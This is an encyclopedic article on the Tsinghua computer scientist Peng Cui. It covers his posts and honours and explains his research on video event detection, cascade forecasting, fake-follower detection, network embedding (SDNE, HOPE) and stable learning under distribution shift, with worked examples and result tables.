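# Peng Cui (崔鹏): career and research of a Tsinghua computer scientist

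## Education, posts, honours and early work on video and social media

Peng Cui (崔鹏) is a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, where he received his PhD in 2010. His best-known work dates mostly from 2016 onwards. It began with methods for representing networks as numbers and moved on to what he calls stable learning, which aims to make predictions that stay reliable when the data change. Since 2025 he has also worked on LimiX, a large model for tabular data.

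The terms "embedding" and "distribution shift" recur throughout his career. An embedding is a short list of numbers (a vector) that represents an object, such as a user, an image or a node in a network. Similar objects have similar vectors. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

### Education and posts

Cui's publication record starts in 2007, three years before his doctorate. By October 2025, his entry in the computer science bibliography dblp, *Peng Cui 0001*, listed 66 journal articles and 175 conference items. The conference items include tutorials and workshop notices as well as research papers.

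Cui was an assistant professor when he spoke at a conference in 2017, according to *Peng Cui*, a speaker biography from MICC, a research centre at the University of Florence. *Peng CUI*, an undated biography from Future Forum, a Chinese organisation that promotes science, describes him as a tenured associate professor. It also mentions his part in running conferences in 2019 and 2020, so he had probably been promoted by about then.

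His present rank is less clear. In January 2026 the computer science department's English faculty page, Tsinghua University's *Peng CUI*, still listed him as "Associate Professor (Tenured)" in its Lab of Media and Network. In a September 2026 report for the Beijing News, *清华团队结构化数据基础模型LimiX-2登顶国际榜单*, 张 (2026) called him a professor in the department and chief scientist of Stable AI (稳准智能), the company that develops LimiX with Tsinghua. He may have been promoted in between, but English faculty pages are often out of date, and Chinese newspapers often call associate professors "professor".

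The department has had a second Peng Cui, who writes his name with the same two characters. dblp lists him as *Peng Cui 0007*, with papers from 2020 to 2023. The two men's papers are easy to confuse because they cover similar subjects. In 2023 both had papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The Peng Cui of this article had one on describing distribution shifts, and his namesake had one on "reliable prediction". Co-authors are the best way to tell the two apart, since the machine learning researcher Jun Zhu is an author of every paper that dblp lists for the namesake up to 2023.

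### Honours

Cui shared a second prize in China's National Natural Science Award for 2018, for the project "Theory and methods of cross-domain collaborative computing of resources for large-scale multimedia" (大规模多媒体的资源跨域协同计算理论方法). He is second of the five recipients in *高校获2018年度国家自然科学奖项目*, a list of winning university projects on the website of Guizhou province's education department. The first is Wenwu Zhu, a Tsinghua colleague and one of his most frequent co-authors, and the others are Zhibo Chen, Fei Wang and Zhi Wang. The list has 28 second prizes and one first prize.

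He also received the ACM China Rising Star Award in 2015, according to MICC's biography of him. Speakers usually supply such biographies themselves. This one also lists four paper and competition prizes and one finalist place, but does not match them to papers. The table below lists each prize with the research papers that dblp records for Cui at the same conference. Where there is only one paper, it is presumably the winner.

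| Year | Prize | Cui's research papers at that conference |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | ACM Multimedia, Grand Challenge Multimodal Award | *Analyzing social media via event facets* |
| 2013 | MMM, Best Paper | *Social Visual Image Ranking for Web Image Search* |
| 2014 | IEEE ICME, Best Paper | *Find you from your friends* |
| 2014 | KDD, Best Paper finalist | *CatchSync*; *FEMA* |
| 2015 | ICDM, Best Student Paper | *From Micro to Macro*; *A General Suspiciousness Metric for Dense Blocks in Multimodal Data* |

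The later biography from Future Forum lists a total of seven best paper awards but does not name them. It also describes Cui as a senior member of the IEEE and the China Computer Federation, an associate editor of four journals, including *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering*, and programme co-chair of the CIKM 2019 and MMM 2020 conferences.

### Finding events in video

Cui's doctoral work was on using computers to follow what happens in video. He wrote regularly with Shiqiang Yang and Lifeng Sun, and surveillance footage was among their first subjects. In 2007 they published a method for finding the segments of surveillance video that contain events and another, with Zhi-Qiang Liu, for detecting anomalies while tracking. Papers on tracking several objects at once followed in 2009, and one on mining patterns of visual events in 2011, according to dblp.

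The anomaly paper used sequential Monte Carlo, a standard technique for tracking something through noisy observations. A tracking program cannot determine exactly where a person is in each frame, so it keeps many guesses, called particles. When a new frame arrives, the program moves each particle according to a model of how people move. It then gives each particle a weight proportional to p(y | x), the probability of seeing frame y if the person were at position x. It draws a new set of particles in proportion to these weights, which tends to duplicate good guesses and drop bad ones. The technique is well suited to detecting anomalies because, if every particle fits the new frame badly, something has happened that the motion model did not allow for.

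Cui's second line of work was sorting clips of human actions by type without labelled examples. He published on this in 2008 with Sun, Yang and Fei Wang, and again in 2012. The method was matrix factorization, which he and Wang soon applied to a quite different kind of data.

### Predicting who shares what

In 2011 Cui, Wang, Yang and Sun published two papers on social influence at the level of the single post, which can vary with what a person shares. For example, someone whose friends pass on every football story may get no response to a recipe. *Who should share what?* had two further co-authors and appeared at SIGIR, the main conference on information retrieval. The other paper, at the AI conference AAAI, presented a "probabilistic hybrid factor" form of matrix factorization, according to dblp's listing.

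The problem can be represented as a table with a row for each user, a column for each post, and a number in each cell for the influence that user would have by sharing that post. Nearly all the cells are empty because most users never share most posts. Standard matrix factorization estimates the missing numbers.

1. Give each user *i* a short vector *u* and each post *j* a short vector *v*, at first with random entries.
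2. Predict the cell for user *i* and post *j* as the inner product *u·v*: multiply the matching entries and add up the results.
3. Compare the predictions with the cells whose true value *r* is known, and adjust all the vectors to make the sum of (*r* − *u·v*)² as small as possible. A penalty on the squared length of the vectors, with a weight λ, keeps the model from merely memorising the known cells.
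4. Use the finished vectors to predict the empty cells.

Suppose each vector has two entries, which turn out to correspond roughly to football and cooking. A user with the vector (0.9, 0.1) and a post with the vector (0.8, 0.3) give a score of 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75. For a keen cook with the vector (0.1, 0.9), the same post scores only 0.35. Once the table is full, the scores in a row rank the posts for one user, and the scores in a column rank the users for one post.

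The probabilistic version treats each known value as *u·v* plus normally distributed noise, and assumes in advance that the entries of the vectors lie near zero. The most probable vectors are then those that minimise the same sum of squared error and penalty, with λ equal to the ratio of the noise variance to the variance of the entries.

This technique is hard to apply to posts. A film can collect ratings for years, but predictions about a post matter most when it is new, and its column is then empty, so there is nothing to fit. The usual remedy is to add information known from the start, such as the words of the post or the user's profile, which is what "hybrid" usually means in recommendation research.

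The vectors *u* and *v* are embeddings, though these papers were about influence and recommendation. Cui continued in this direction with Zhu, a co-author from 2012, using people's social ties to recommend items.

### Forecasting cascades

When one user shares a post and others share it in turn, researchers call the resulting chain a cascade. Most cascades stop almost at once and a few grow enormous, so the practical task is to recognise the large ones early. Cui, Wang, Zhu, Yang and two colleagues addressed this task in *Cascading outbreak prediction in networks* at the data mining conference KDD in 2013. *From Micro to Macro* followed at ICDM in 2015, with Linyun Yu as first author and Chaoming Song among the co-authors. dblp lists a 2017 journal article by the same five authors that applies a survival model to cascades.

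Survival models come from medicine, where they describe how long patients live after a treatment. The central quantity is S(t), the probability that an event has not yet happened by time t. For a cascade, the event is a repost. If N of a user's followers will eventually repost something, about N × (1 − S(t)) of them will have done so by time t, so a forecaster who has counted n reposts can estimate the final number as n / (1 − S(t)). For example, if 40% of the reposts a user receives usually arrive within the first hour, twenty reposts in that hour suggest a final total of about fifty. Adding up these estimates for everyone who has joined the cascade gives an estimate of its final size.

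The method is weakest in the first minutes, when a warning would be most useful, because 1 − S(t) is tiny and a single extra repost can double the forecast. S(t) also varies, since people respond more slowly at night. Yu, Cui and colleagues published a "temporally heterogeneous" survival framework for social behaviour at KDD in 2017. Cui returned to survival models in 2024 with a paper on keeping them accurate under distribution shift.

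### Catching fake followers

Cui's work with Christos Faloutsos, a Carnegie Mellon University specialist in mining large networks, began with behaviour that looks social but is not. Their best-known joint paper is *CatchSync*, which Meng Jiang, Cui, Alex Beutel, Faloutsos and Yang presented at KDD in 2014. *CatchSync* deals with synchronized behaviour in large directed graphs, which are networks whose links have a direction, as when one account follows another without being followed back. dblp also lists companion papers by the same group on "suspicious following behavior" in networks of many millions of nodes and on "lockstep" behaviour.

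Synchrony is a useful clue that followers have been bought, because a seller has to make the accounts they control follow each paying customer. The seller can give every account a plausible name and photograph, but the accounts still have to follow the same customers. Such overlap would hardly ever occur by chance. In a network of ten million accounts, two users who each follow a hundred others at random would have on average 0.001 of them in common.

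But real people do not choose at random. Millions follow the same singers and footballers, so a detector that flagged every shared taste would flag many honest users. Any method of this kind needs to measure both how similar users are and what is ordinary in that network.

After their work on fraud, Cui and Faloutsos published models of how social networks gain members and links, including NetTide in 2016. Chengxi Zang was among their co-authors.

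### From hashing to embedding

Cui and Zhu also studied how to search large collections of images and other media. Several of their papers between 2013 and 2015 used hashing, which gives each item a short string of zeros and ones so that similar items get similar strings. A computer can compare two strings quickly by counting the places where they differ. Each string is in effect an embedding whose entries can take only two values.

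One of these papers, on "non-transitive" hashing, concerned a general problem with embeddings. If A lies near B in a space and B lies near C, then A cannot be far from C, but similarity between real things often does not carry over in this way. One photograph may show the same beach as a second, and the second the same person as a third, while the first and third have nothing in common.

Mingdong Ou was the first author of that paper, and Daixin Wang led two others on hashing that year. According to dblp, each was first author of a 2016 KDD paper with Cui and Zhu on embedding whole networks. Ou's paper introduced the method HOPE, and Wang's introduced SDNE.

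## Network embedding: the SDNE and HOPE methods of 2016

Cui worked on network embedding mainly with Wenwu Zhu and with Jian Pei, a data mining researcher then at Simon Fraser University in Canada. Network embedding represents a network's nodes as vectors and aims to preserve the network's structure in them. The two methods Cui's group presented at KDD in 2016 are still among the best known. In March 2026 the website Paper Digest ranked the SDNE paper, *Structural Deep Network Embedding* by Wang, Cui and Zhu (2016), third among the most influential papers from that conference, and the HOPE paper, *Asymmetric Transitivity Preserving Graph Embedding* by Ou, Cui and colleagues (2016), fifth.

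### Why networks need vectors

A network is usually described by a link table, or adjacency matrix, with a row and a column for every node and a 1 in each cell where the row's node links to the column's node. These tables are huge and almost empty. Ou and colleagues used a network from the Chinese microblogging site Tencent Weibo with 1,944,589 users and 50,655,143 links. Its table has about 3.8 trillion cells, and roughly one in 75,000 holds a link.

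Storing only the links saves space, but it does not make the network easy to analyse. Cui, Wang and colleagues pointed out in *A Survey on Network Embedding* (2017) that even finding the distance between two nodes can require tracing many paths. The work is also hard to divide between machines, because a node on one machine may have neighbours on all the others. Most machine learning methods are designed for examples that are separate vectors of manageable length, but a node's row has one entry for every node in the network.

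Once each node has a vector of perhaps a hundred numbers, ordinary machine learning methods can handle these tasks. A program can predict whether two nodes will link by taking the inner product of their vectors, much as Cui's earlier work predicted who would share a post. To sort bloggers by interest, it can train any standard classifier on the vectors of bloggers whose interests are known.

Many zeros in the table stand for links that are merely missing, such as one between two friends who have not yet found each other on the site. Cui and colleagues warned that a plain factorization of the table tends to produce vectors that fit these zeros as closely as the real links, and so predict new links badly.

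Two earlier methods had dealt with this in different ways. DeepWalk (2014) borrows a technique from language processing that learns a vector for each word by predicting the words around it. It follows random paths from node to node and treats each path as a sentence, so nodes that often occur close together on these paths get similar vectors. LINE (2015) uses two explicit measures of similarity. Two nodes have first-order proximity if a link joins them, and second-order proximity if they have many neighbours in common, even if they aren't linked themselves.

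### SDNE: rebuilding each node's links

DeepWalk and LINE are "shallow" methods, which store a table of vectors and adjust its entries directly. SDNE instead computes the vectors with a deep neural network, on the argument that the structure of real networks is too non-linear for shallow methods to capture.

The network is an autoencoder, which has two halves. The encoder takes node *i*'s row of the link table, xᵢ, and passes it through several layers to produce a short vector yᵢ. The decoder then tries to rebuild the row from yᵢ alone, giving x̂ᵢ. Zhu, Wang and Cui (2020), in *Deep Learning for Learning Graph Representations*, gave the loss that training minimises:

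L = Σᵢ ‖(x̂ᵢ − xᵢ) ⊙ bᵢ‖² + α Σᵢⱼ sᵢⱼ ‖yᵢ − yⱼ‖² + ν L_reg

The first term measures the errors in the rebuilt rows. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, and bᵢ contains a 1 for each absent link and a larger number for each observed one. If that number is 10, an error on an observed link adds 100 times as much to the loss as the same error on an absent one, because the loss squares the weighted error. Without this weighting, a decoder that always predicted "no link" would score almost perfectly on a sparse network. The term preserves second-order proximity, since nodes with similar neighbours have similar rows and the encoder gives them similar vectors.

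The second term preserves first-order proximity by penalising linked nodes whose vectors are far apart. The penalty is weighted by sᵢⱼ, the strength of the link between nodes *i* and *j*, which is zero if there is no link. On its own, this term would be useless, because placing every node at the same point would reduce it to zero. The first term prevents that, as a decoder cannot rebuild different rows from identical vectors. The number α sets the balance between the two terms, and L_reg penalises large weights in the neural network to limit overfitting.

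Zhu and colleagues estimate that training time grows in proportion to the number of nodes, reasoning that a person's number of friends does not grow with the network. This looks optimistic because the first term covers every cell of the table, including the zeros, so the work in a direct implementation grows with the square of the number of nodes.

Wang and colleagues tested SDNE on five networks, which seminar slides by 周 (2019), *网络表示学习 SDNE*, list as the social networks BlogCatalog, Flickr and YouTube, a network from the general relativity section of arXiv, and the text collection 20-Newsgroup. They compared it with DeepWalk, LINE, GraRep and Laplacian Eigenmaps, and reported that SDNE reconstructed the original networks significantly better and also did better at classifying nodes, predicting links and visualizing networks. The reconstruction result is the least surprising, because SDNE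 is trained on that task. These comparisons do not establish that depth caused the gains, because SDNE also differs from the other methods in its loss. *Machine Learning on Graphs* (2020), a taxonomy of the field, notes that some shallow methods also use the second term of SDNE's loss.

### HOPE: keeping the direction of links

The distance between two vectors and their inner product are the same in both directions, which suits friendships but not directed networks, such as those of followers or citations. If A follows B and B follows C, A may well come to follow C, but C has no particular reason to follow A. Ou and colleagues called this asymmetric transitivity and checked for it in Tencent Weibo and in Cora, a network of citations between academic papers. In both, the more two-step paths led from one node to another, the more often there was also a direct link in the same direction.

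HOPE therefore gives each node two vectors, a source vector for its outgoing links and a target vector for its incoming ones. The score for a link from *i* to *j* is the inner product of *i*'s source vector and *j*'s target vector. Two vectors alone are not enough, as Ou and colleagues explained in their conference slides: they allow the scores to differ by direction, but do not make a path from A to C through B count in favour of a link from A to C. For that, HOPE fits the vectors to a similarity measure that counts indirect paths. The usual choice is the Katz index:

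S = βA + β²A² + β³A³ + …

Here A is the link table, and the cells of A² and A³ count the paths of two and three steps. The decay β makes longer paths count for less. Take a network with only two links, from A to B and from B to C, and let β be 0.5. The similarity from A to B is 0.5, since there is one path of one step. From A to C it is 0.5² = 0.25, and from C to A it is 0 because no path leads back. The following vectors reproduce all these values exactly:

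| Node | Source vector | Target vector |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 0.25) | (0, 0) |
| B | (0, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| C | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |

The score from A to C, for example, is 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. With one vector per node, the score from C to A would have to be the same.

If a network contains loops, paths can go round them for ever, so the sum is finite only if β is less than 1 divided by the spectral radius of A (the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues). The HOPE paper mistakenly gives the limit as the spectral radius itself. The code that Ou and colleagues released sets β by default to 0.5 divided by the spectral radius, which is below the correct limit.

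For a real network, the best vectors of length K come from a singular value decomposition of S, which splits the matrix into simple components ordered by size. HOPE keeps the K largest, and the squared error is the sum of the squares of the singular values it drops. Computing S first would be impractical for a large network, because the work grows with the cube of the number of nodes and S has far fewer zeros than the link table.

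HOPE avoids this by using the fact that S = (I − βA)⁻¹βA, where I is the identity matrix. Both I − βA and βA are as sparse as the link table. A generalized form of the decomposition takes these two matrices as input and finds the components of S without computing S. It repeatedly multiplies the sparse matrices by matrices with only K columns, so for a fixed K and number of rounds, the running time grows in proportion to the number of links. Other similarity measures, including a version of Google's PageRank, fit the same form.

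To test recommendations, Ou and colleagues chose 1,000 users at random, hid a fifth of the accounts each one followed, and had each method rank likely candidates. The table gives the mean average precision, which is higher when the hidden accounts come near the top of the list.

| Method | Weibo, top 10 | Weibo, top 50 | Twitter, top 10 | Twitter, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOPE | 0.2295 | 0.1869 | 0.1000 | 0.0881 |
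| Common neighbours | 0.1217 | 0.1031 | 0.0394 | 0.0379 |
| Adamic-Adar | 0.1173 | 0.0990 | 0.0455 | 0.0442 |
| PPE | 0.0928 | 0.0845 | 0.0061 | 0.0077 |
| DeepWalk | 0.0635 | 0.0583 | 0.0006 | 0.0008 |
| LINE, second-order | 0.0510 | 0.0510 | 0.0044 | 0.0043 |
| LINE, first-order | 0 | 0 | 0.0209 | 0.0221 |

HOPE won by a wide margin. Common neighbours and Adamic-Adar, which are not embeddings, came next, ahead of every other embedding. Common neighbours counts the two-step paths between two users, and Adamic-Adar does the same but gives less weight to paths through well-connected people. For lists of 100 on Weibo, HOPE's published lead over Adamic-Adar shrinks to 8%, though that column may contain misprints, since DeepWalk's score suddenly drops to 0.004.

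Mara, Lijffijt and de Bie (2020), in *Benchmarking Network Embedding Models for Link Prediction*, tested 17 embedding methods consistently and found little progress in recent years. Simple heuristics still outperformed many of the methods. Earlier papers had been hard to compare because they used different measures of success.

### Networks that change

Social networks constantly gain members and links, which is difficult for methods that compute every vector at once. If a new node's links are known, SDNE's trained encoder can turn its row of the adjacency matrix into a vector. This fails for a new node with no links. HOPE's factorization covers only the nodes that were present when it ran.

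Cui's group spent much of 2018 on this problem, often with Zhu and Pei. *Learning From Networks*, a KDD tutorial by Huang, Cui and colleagues (2019), presented several of the resulting methods. DHPE updates HOPE's vectors after each change instead of recalculating them from scratch. Each update is an approximation, so errors build up and the vectors occasionally need a full recalculation. Another method, TIMERS, estimates how much of the current error comes from these updates and recalculates only when that part passes a threshold. For the same number of recalculations, it improved on earlier schedules by 27% to 42%.

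The group applied its work to WeChat's news recommendation system, where the network changed quickly. The system received 81 articles and 1,400 reading records every second, and more than 73% of articles stopped being read within six hours. The group therefore spent more of the computation on new nodes and links than on old ones.

### The move to graph neural networks

SDNE and HOPE also use only a network's links. They ignore attributes such as what a user writes or what a paper is about, which are often the best clue to a node's type, especially when it has few links. Graph neural networks can use both links and attributes. Each node starts with a vector of its attributes, and each layer of the model combines that vector with those of the node's neighbours. The same learned weights apply to every node, so a trained model can often handle new nodes or even a new network. A graph neural network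 can also be trained directly for a task such as classifying papers, whereas SDNE and HOPE first produce general-purpose vectors.

Cui's research moved in the same direction. The 2017 survey, whose journal version appeared in 2019, mostly covered ways of turning links into vectors. In December 2018, Ziwei Zhang, Cui and Zhu released a second survey, *Deep Learning on Graphs*, which gave graph neural networks a central place and classed SDNE as an early graph autoencoder. The 2019 tutorial spent two hours each on network embedding and graph neural networks. By then, Cui was also working on causality.

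His best-known paper on graph neural networks is *Heterogeneous Graph Attention Network* (2019), with Xiao Wang as first author. The model, HAN, is for networks with several types of node, such as authors, papers and conferences. Two authors may be connected because they wrote a paper together, or because they published at the same conference. Researchers call each such type of route a meta-path. *Network representation learning systematic review* (2021) describes HAN as having two levels of attention, meaning learned weights that decide how much each input counts:

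1. For each meta-path, HAN weights an author's neighbours and averages their vectors. A close collaborator may count for more than a one-off co-author.
2. It then weights the meta-paths themselves and combines their results into one vector for the author.

In a test on classifying authors by research area, the meta-path through conferences received the most weight, which makes sense because conferences specialise. Users still have to choose the meta-paths in advance.

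Graph neural networks have largely replaced methods like SDNE and HOPE where nodes have useful attributes, but some newer models still give each node separate source and target vectors, as HOPE did. *Gravity-Inspired Graph Autoencoders for Directed Link Prediction* (2019) describes one such autoencoder, though the paper's own gravity-inspired model predicted directed links significantly better.

Shallow embeddings remain useful when a network's links are the only data, or when another model supplies other information. *Model-independent methods for embedding directed networks into Euclidean and hyperbolic spaces* (2022) uses HOPE for networks with no data beyond their links. In *Taxonomy Enrichment with Text and Graph Vector Representations* (2022), HOPE's vectors are one input to a system that adds new words to a taxonomy. The task fits asymmetric transitivity well. A poodle is a dog and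 a dog is an animal, so a poodle is an animal, but an animal is not necessarily a poodle. HOPE's vectors contain no information about the words' meanings, so in that system they complement vectors learned from text.

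## Stable learning: prediction that survives a change in the data

From 2017, Cui mainly studied the tendency of ordinary machine learning models to fail on data that differ from their training data. A program trained on photographs of dogs, most of them taken on grass, may learn to detect grass instead of dogs. It will then do well on new photographs from the same source but fail on a dog in the snow. Methods for correcting such distribution shift already existed, but most need data from the setting where the model will be used, which are often unavailable.

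Stable learning methods aim to predict uniformly well in any test environment, using only the training data. According to *Improving Multi-Interest Network with Stable Learning* (2022), a paper on recommender systems, most of them first give each training example a weight, chosen to make the features statistically independent, and then train the model on the weighted examples.

### Borrowing from causal inference

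The weights come from research on treatment effects. Suppose a company wants to know whether an advertisement makes people buy. If the people who saw it were younger than those who did not, a plain comparison mixes the effect of the advertisement with the effect of age, which is called a confounder. One remedy is to weight the people in one group so that their average age matches the other group's. If the company has measured and balanced every confounder, it can attribute the remaining difference in purchases to the advertisement.

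In 2017 Cui published two papers on this problem with Kun Kuang, then at Tsinghua, and Bo Li of the university's School of Economics and Management. *Treatment Effect Estimation with Data-Driven Variable Decomposition* presented an algorithm that separates confounders from variables that only help to explain the outcome. *Estimating Treatment Effect in the Wild via Differentiated Confounder Balancing* gave some confounders more importance than others when balancing them.

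Both papers dealt with one known treatment. In prediction, any of hundreds of features might matter, and nobody knows in advance which ones do. Shen, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Causally Regularized Learning with Agnostic Data Selection Bias*, got round this by treating every feature in turn as the treatment and all the others as confounders. (The paper's original title was *On Image Classification: Correlation v.s. Causality*.) A separate set of weights for each feature would be too expensive, so they looked for a single set that balances all the features at once. For features that are either present (1) or absent (0), it minimises

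Σⱼ ‖mean(x₋ⱼ | xⱼ = 1) − mean(x₋ⱼ | xⱼ = 0)‖²

x₋ⱼ is all the features except *j*, and the means are weighted. Training minimises this imbalance together with the weighted error of a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes.

Take 100 photographs in which the correct label depends only on the animal, but the background usually agrees with it:

| | Grass | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | 40 | 10 |
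| Cat | 10 | 40 |

A program that looked only at the background would be right 80% of the time. If each photograph in the large cells is given a weight of 0.625 and each one in the small cells a weight of 2.5, every cell counts as 25 photographs. Dogs then make up half the weight on grass and half on snow, so the background alone predicts no better than chance, while the animal still predicts every label.

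Weighting reduces the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which here is 100² / 156.25 = 64. The weighted photographs carry about as much information as 64 unweighted ones. If the small cells held only one photograph each and the large ones 49, the effective size would fall to about 8. If the small cells were empty, no weights could balance the data.

### Early tests and the work with Susan Athey

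Shen and colleagues tested the method on ten categories of photograph, each divided into five contexts such as grass, beach and snow. They trained on three contexts, tuned the settings on a fourth and tested on the fifth. Their method had the highest accuracy in nine categories. For dogs it reached 72.7%, against 58.6% for the next-best method. It relied mostly on features of the object itself, such as a dog's nose or fur, whereas plain logistic regression often relied on the background. The gain was much smaller on Office-Caltech, a standard set of images from four sources, where the method averaged 89.5% and the next-best 88.8%.

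The economist Susan Athey and Ruoxuan Xiong, both at Stanford, joined the group for *Stable Prediction across Unknown Environments* (Kuang et al., 2018), which set out the assumptions more fully. The paper divides the features into stable ones, S, and noisy ones, V. It assumes that P(y | s, v) = P(y | s) in every environment, so the noisy features add no information about the outcome y once the stable ones are known. It also assumes overlap, meaning that each feature can be present or absent whatever the values of the others. Weights proportional to 1/P(x), where P(x) is the probability of a combination of features, then make all the features independent, and only the stable ones remain related to the outcome. In the example above, 1/0.4 and 1/0.1 have the same one-to-four ratio as the weights given there.

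The overlap condition is hard to meet. Twenty yes-or-no features have 1,048,576 possible combinations, and the largest sample in the paper's simulations had 4,000 cases. The method therefore compresses the features with an autoencoder, the same kind of network as in SDNE, and balances the compressed version.

The team also tested it on 107,999 WeChat users' responses to an advertisement for handbags. They trained on users in their twenties and tested on four age groups. The method matched the other methods on users in their twenties and had the lowest error in the three older groups. Yet its error varied more between groups, which made it less stable than the others by the paper's measure. The proportion of users who liked the advertisement differed between age groups, and when the team resampled the data to equalize that proportion, their method was the most stable. A company could not make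 that correction for future users, because it would need to know their responses in advance.

### Why correlated features do damage

In the example with dogs and cats, a model that saw both features would ignore the background even without weights, because the animal predicts the label perfectly. Weighting helps when data are scarce or the model is too simple to capture the true relation. Shen, Cui and colleagues analysed the case of a model that is too simple in *Stable Learning via Sample Reweighting* (2019), written with Tong Zhang, a machine learning theorist then at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology.

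They assumed that the outcome follows a linear formula plus a small term b(x), never larger than δ, which a linear model leaves out. Even with unlimited data, this term can distort the estimated slopes by as much as δ/γ, where γ² is the smallest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix. For two standardised features with positive correlation ρ, γ² is 1 − ρ. The distortion is at most δ if the features are uncorrelated, but can reach 10δ if their correlation is 0.99. It does little harm in training, because the errors in the two slopes nearly cancel while the features rise and fall together, but they no longer cancel once the correlation changes.

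The remedy, called SRDO, estimates the weights in three steps:

1. Make a shuffled copy of the data by drawing each feature's values separately at random, so that the features are unrelated.
2. Train a classifier to tell shuffled rows from original ones.
3. Weight each original row by the classifier's odds that it is a shuffled one.

Dogs in the snow would make up 25% of the shuffled rows and 10% of the original ones, and the ratio of the two is the earlier weight of 2.5.

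Uneven weights also magnify random noise, so the method needs plenty of data. The table shows the average prediction error in simulations with a correlation of 0.9 in the training data. The figures in brackets are the standard deviations across test environments.

| Training examples | Ordinary least squares | With SRDO weights |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1.382 (0.153) | 1.385 (0.126) |
| 2,000 | 1.613 (0.263) | 1.384 (0.150) |
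| 10,000 | 1.574 (0.243) | 1.269 (0.093) |

With 500 examples, weighting made the error steadier but no smaller. The simulation also favoured the method, since b(x) lay in exactly the direction where the theory predicts the most damage. In a more realistic test, on house prices in King County in the United States, the team trained on houses built between 1900 and 1919. SRDO did about as well as the competing methods on houses from the first two of six building periods and much better on the later ones.

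### StableNet

Photographs have no ready-made table of features, so the method has to balance the features that a neural network learns. These features are often related in ways that correlation does not measure. For example, if A is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and B is A², their correlation is zero even though A determines B.

*Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with random Fourier features, which are functions of the form √2 cos(ωx + φ) with ω and φ drawn at random. Its method, StableNet, applies about five such functions to each of two learned features and calculates the covariance between each result for one feature and each result for the other. All 25 covariances should be close to zero if the features are independent, but some will usually be larger if the features are related, even non-linearly. The sum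 of the squared covariances measures dependence, and StableNet chooses the sample weights that minimise the total over all pairs of features. It alternates between updating the network and updating the sample weights.

A network trains on only a small batch of images at a time, too few to balance properly. StableNet therefore keeps running averages of features and image weights from earlier batches and balances each new batch together with them. The trained network makes predictions without the image weights.

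The main tests used three collections of images. PACS contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches, and VLCS combines four sets of photographs. NICO, which Yue He, Shen and Cui had built for research on distribution shift, has nearly 25,000 images of animals and vehicles, sorted by context. In the "unbalanced" tests, one training domain had five times as many images as each of the others. In the "flexible" tests, the dominant domain also differed between classes. During training, RSC, one of the strongest rival methods, mutes the features that a network relies on most. The figures are average accuracy in per cent.

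| Test | ResNet-18 (plain training) | RSC | StableNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, classic | 79.90 | 85.15 | 84.69 |
| VLCS, classic | 72.48 | 76.16 | 77.65 |
| PACS, unbalanced | 72.93 | 76.06 | 79.66 |
| VLCS, unbalanced | 61.54 | 64.33 | 67.99 |
| PACS, unbalanced and flexible | 39.02 | 39.49 | 45.14 |
| VLCS, unbalanced and flexible | 73.77 | 74.81 | 79.15 |
| NICO, unbalanced and flexible | 51.71 | 57.59 | 59.76 |

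StableNet beat plain training in every test and lost to RSC only on classic PACS. Its lead over RSC was larger when the domains were unbalanced, as they probably are in most unsorted collections.

### What the theory proves

In *A Theoretical Analysis on Independence-driven Importance Weighting for Covariate-shift Generalization*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explained the methods as a way of selecting features. They defined the minimal stable variable set as the smallest set S for which E[Y | S] = E[Y | X], so the features outside S do not improve the prediction of Y's expected value. They proved that, with perfect weights and unlimited data, weighted linear regression gives every feature outside this set a coefficient of zero.

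This is because, once the weights have made the features independent with mean zero, the coefficient of feature Xᵢ is E[XᵢY] / E[Xᵢ²]. If the expected value of Y depends only on the other features, Xᵢ is unrelated to it, so the numerator is zero. Each feature in the set has a nonzero coefficient under some suitable weights, but may have a coefficient of zero under others. This can happen when Y is related to the feature but not correlated with it, as with A and A² above.

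The result holds even when the true relation is non-linear, but it assumes covariate shift, meaning that the inputs may change but their relation to the outcome does not. The test data must also cover the same range of inputs as the training data. More data does not remove the error that comes from imperfect weights. The theory covers only regression and two-way classification. It does not explain StableNet's results on PACS and NICO, because those datasets have many classes and their tests hold out whole domains.

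The theorems also imply that any larger set containing S, including the set of all features, is just as good in principle. Selecting features can therefore help only when the data or the model is limited. In simulations with ten features, five of them relevant, and 10,000 training examples, a neural network predicted best with exactly those five.

### Older causal approaches

Others had already used causality to make predictions more stable. In *Causal inference by using invariant prediction* (2016), Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen compared data from several environments and looked for features whose relation to the outcome was the same in all of them. Arjovsky and colleagues applied a similar idea to neural networks in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). They looked for a representation of the data on which the same classifier works best in every training environment.

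Kuang and colleagues objected in 2018 that invariance methods depend on diverse training environments and cannot handle shifts absent from those environments. Many are also impractical with a large number of features, because the computation they require grows exponentially in the worst case. Stable learning can start from a single dataset with no environment labels, but the early image experiment did use context labels, since the team tuned the method on a context that was missing from the training data.

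Lin, Zhu and Cui (2022) showed in *ZIN* that learning invariant features without environment labels is impossible in general unless there is more information or a further assumption. Stable learning assumes that the relation between inputs and outcome stays fixed. The goal of stable learning was not new. The group contributed a way to pursue it by weighting a single dataset, which is useful but hardly a new paradigm.

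In *Stable learning establishes some common ground between causal inference and machine learning*, a 2022 article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Cui and Athey argued that causal inference can improve prediction where stability, explainability and fairness matter. Researchers usually see it as a way to extend machine learning from prediction to decisions. Cui and Athey also presented stable learning as a way to connect the careful models of causal inference with black-box machine learning.

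### Costs, benchmarks and other kinds of shift

The loss of effective sample size remains the main practical drawback. Because the methods do not identify which features are stable, they try to make all features independent, including useful ones that naturally occur together, such as a dog's nose and fur. Cui's group has tried to reduce this loss. *Stable Learning via Sparse Variable Independence* (2022) alternates between weighting samples and discarding features, so it does not have to make the stable features independent of one another. *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (2025) averages several sets of weights to reduce their variance.

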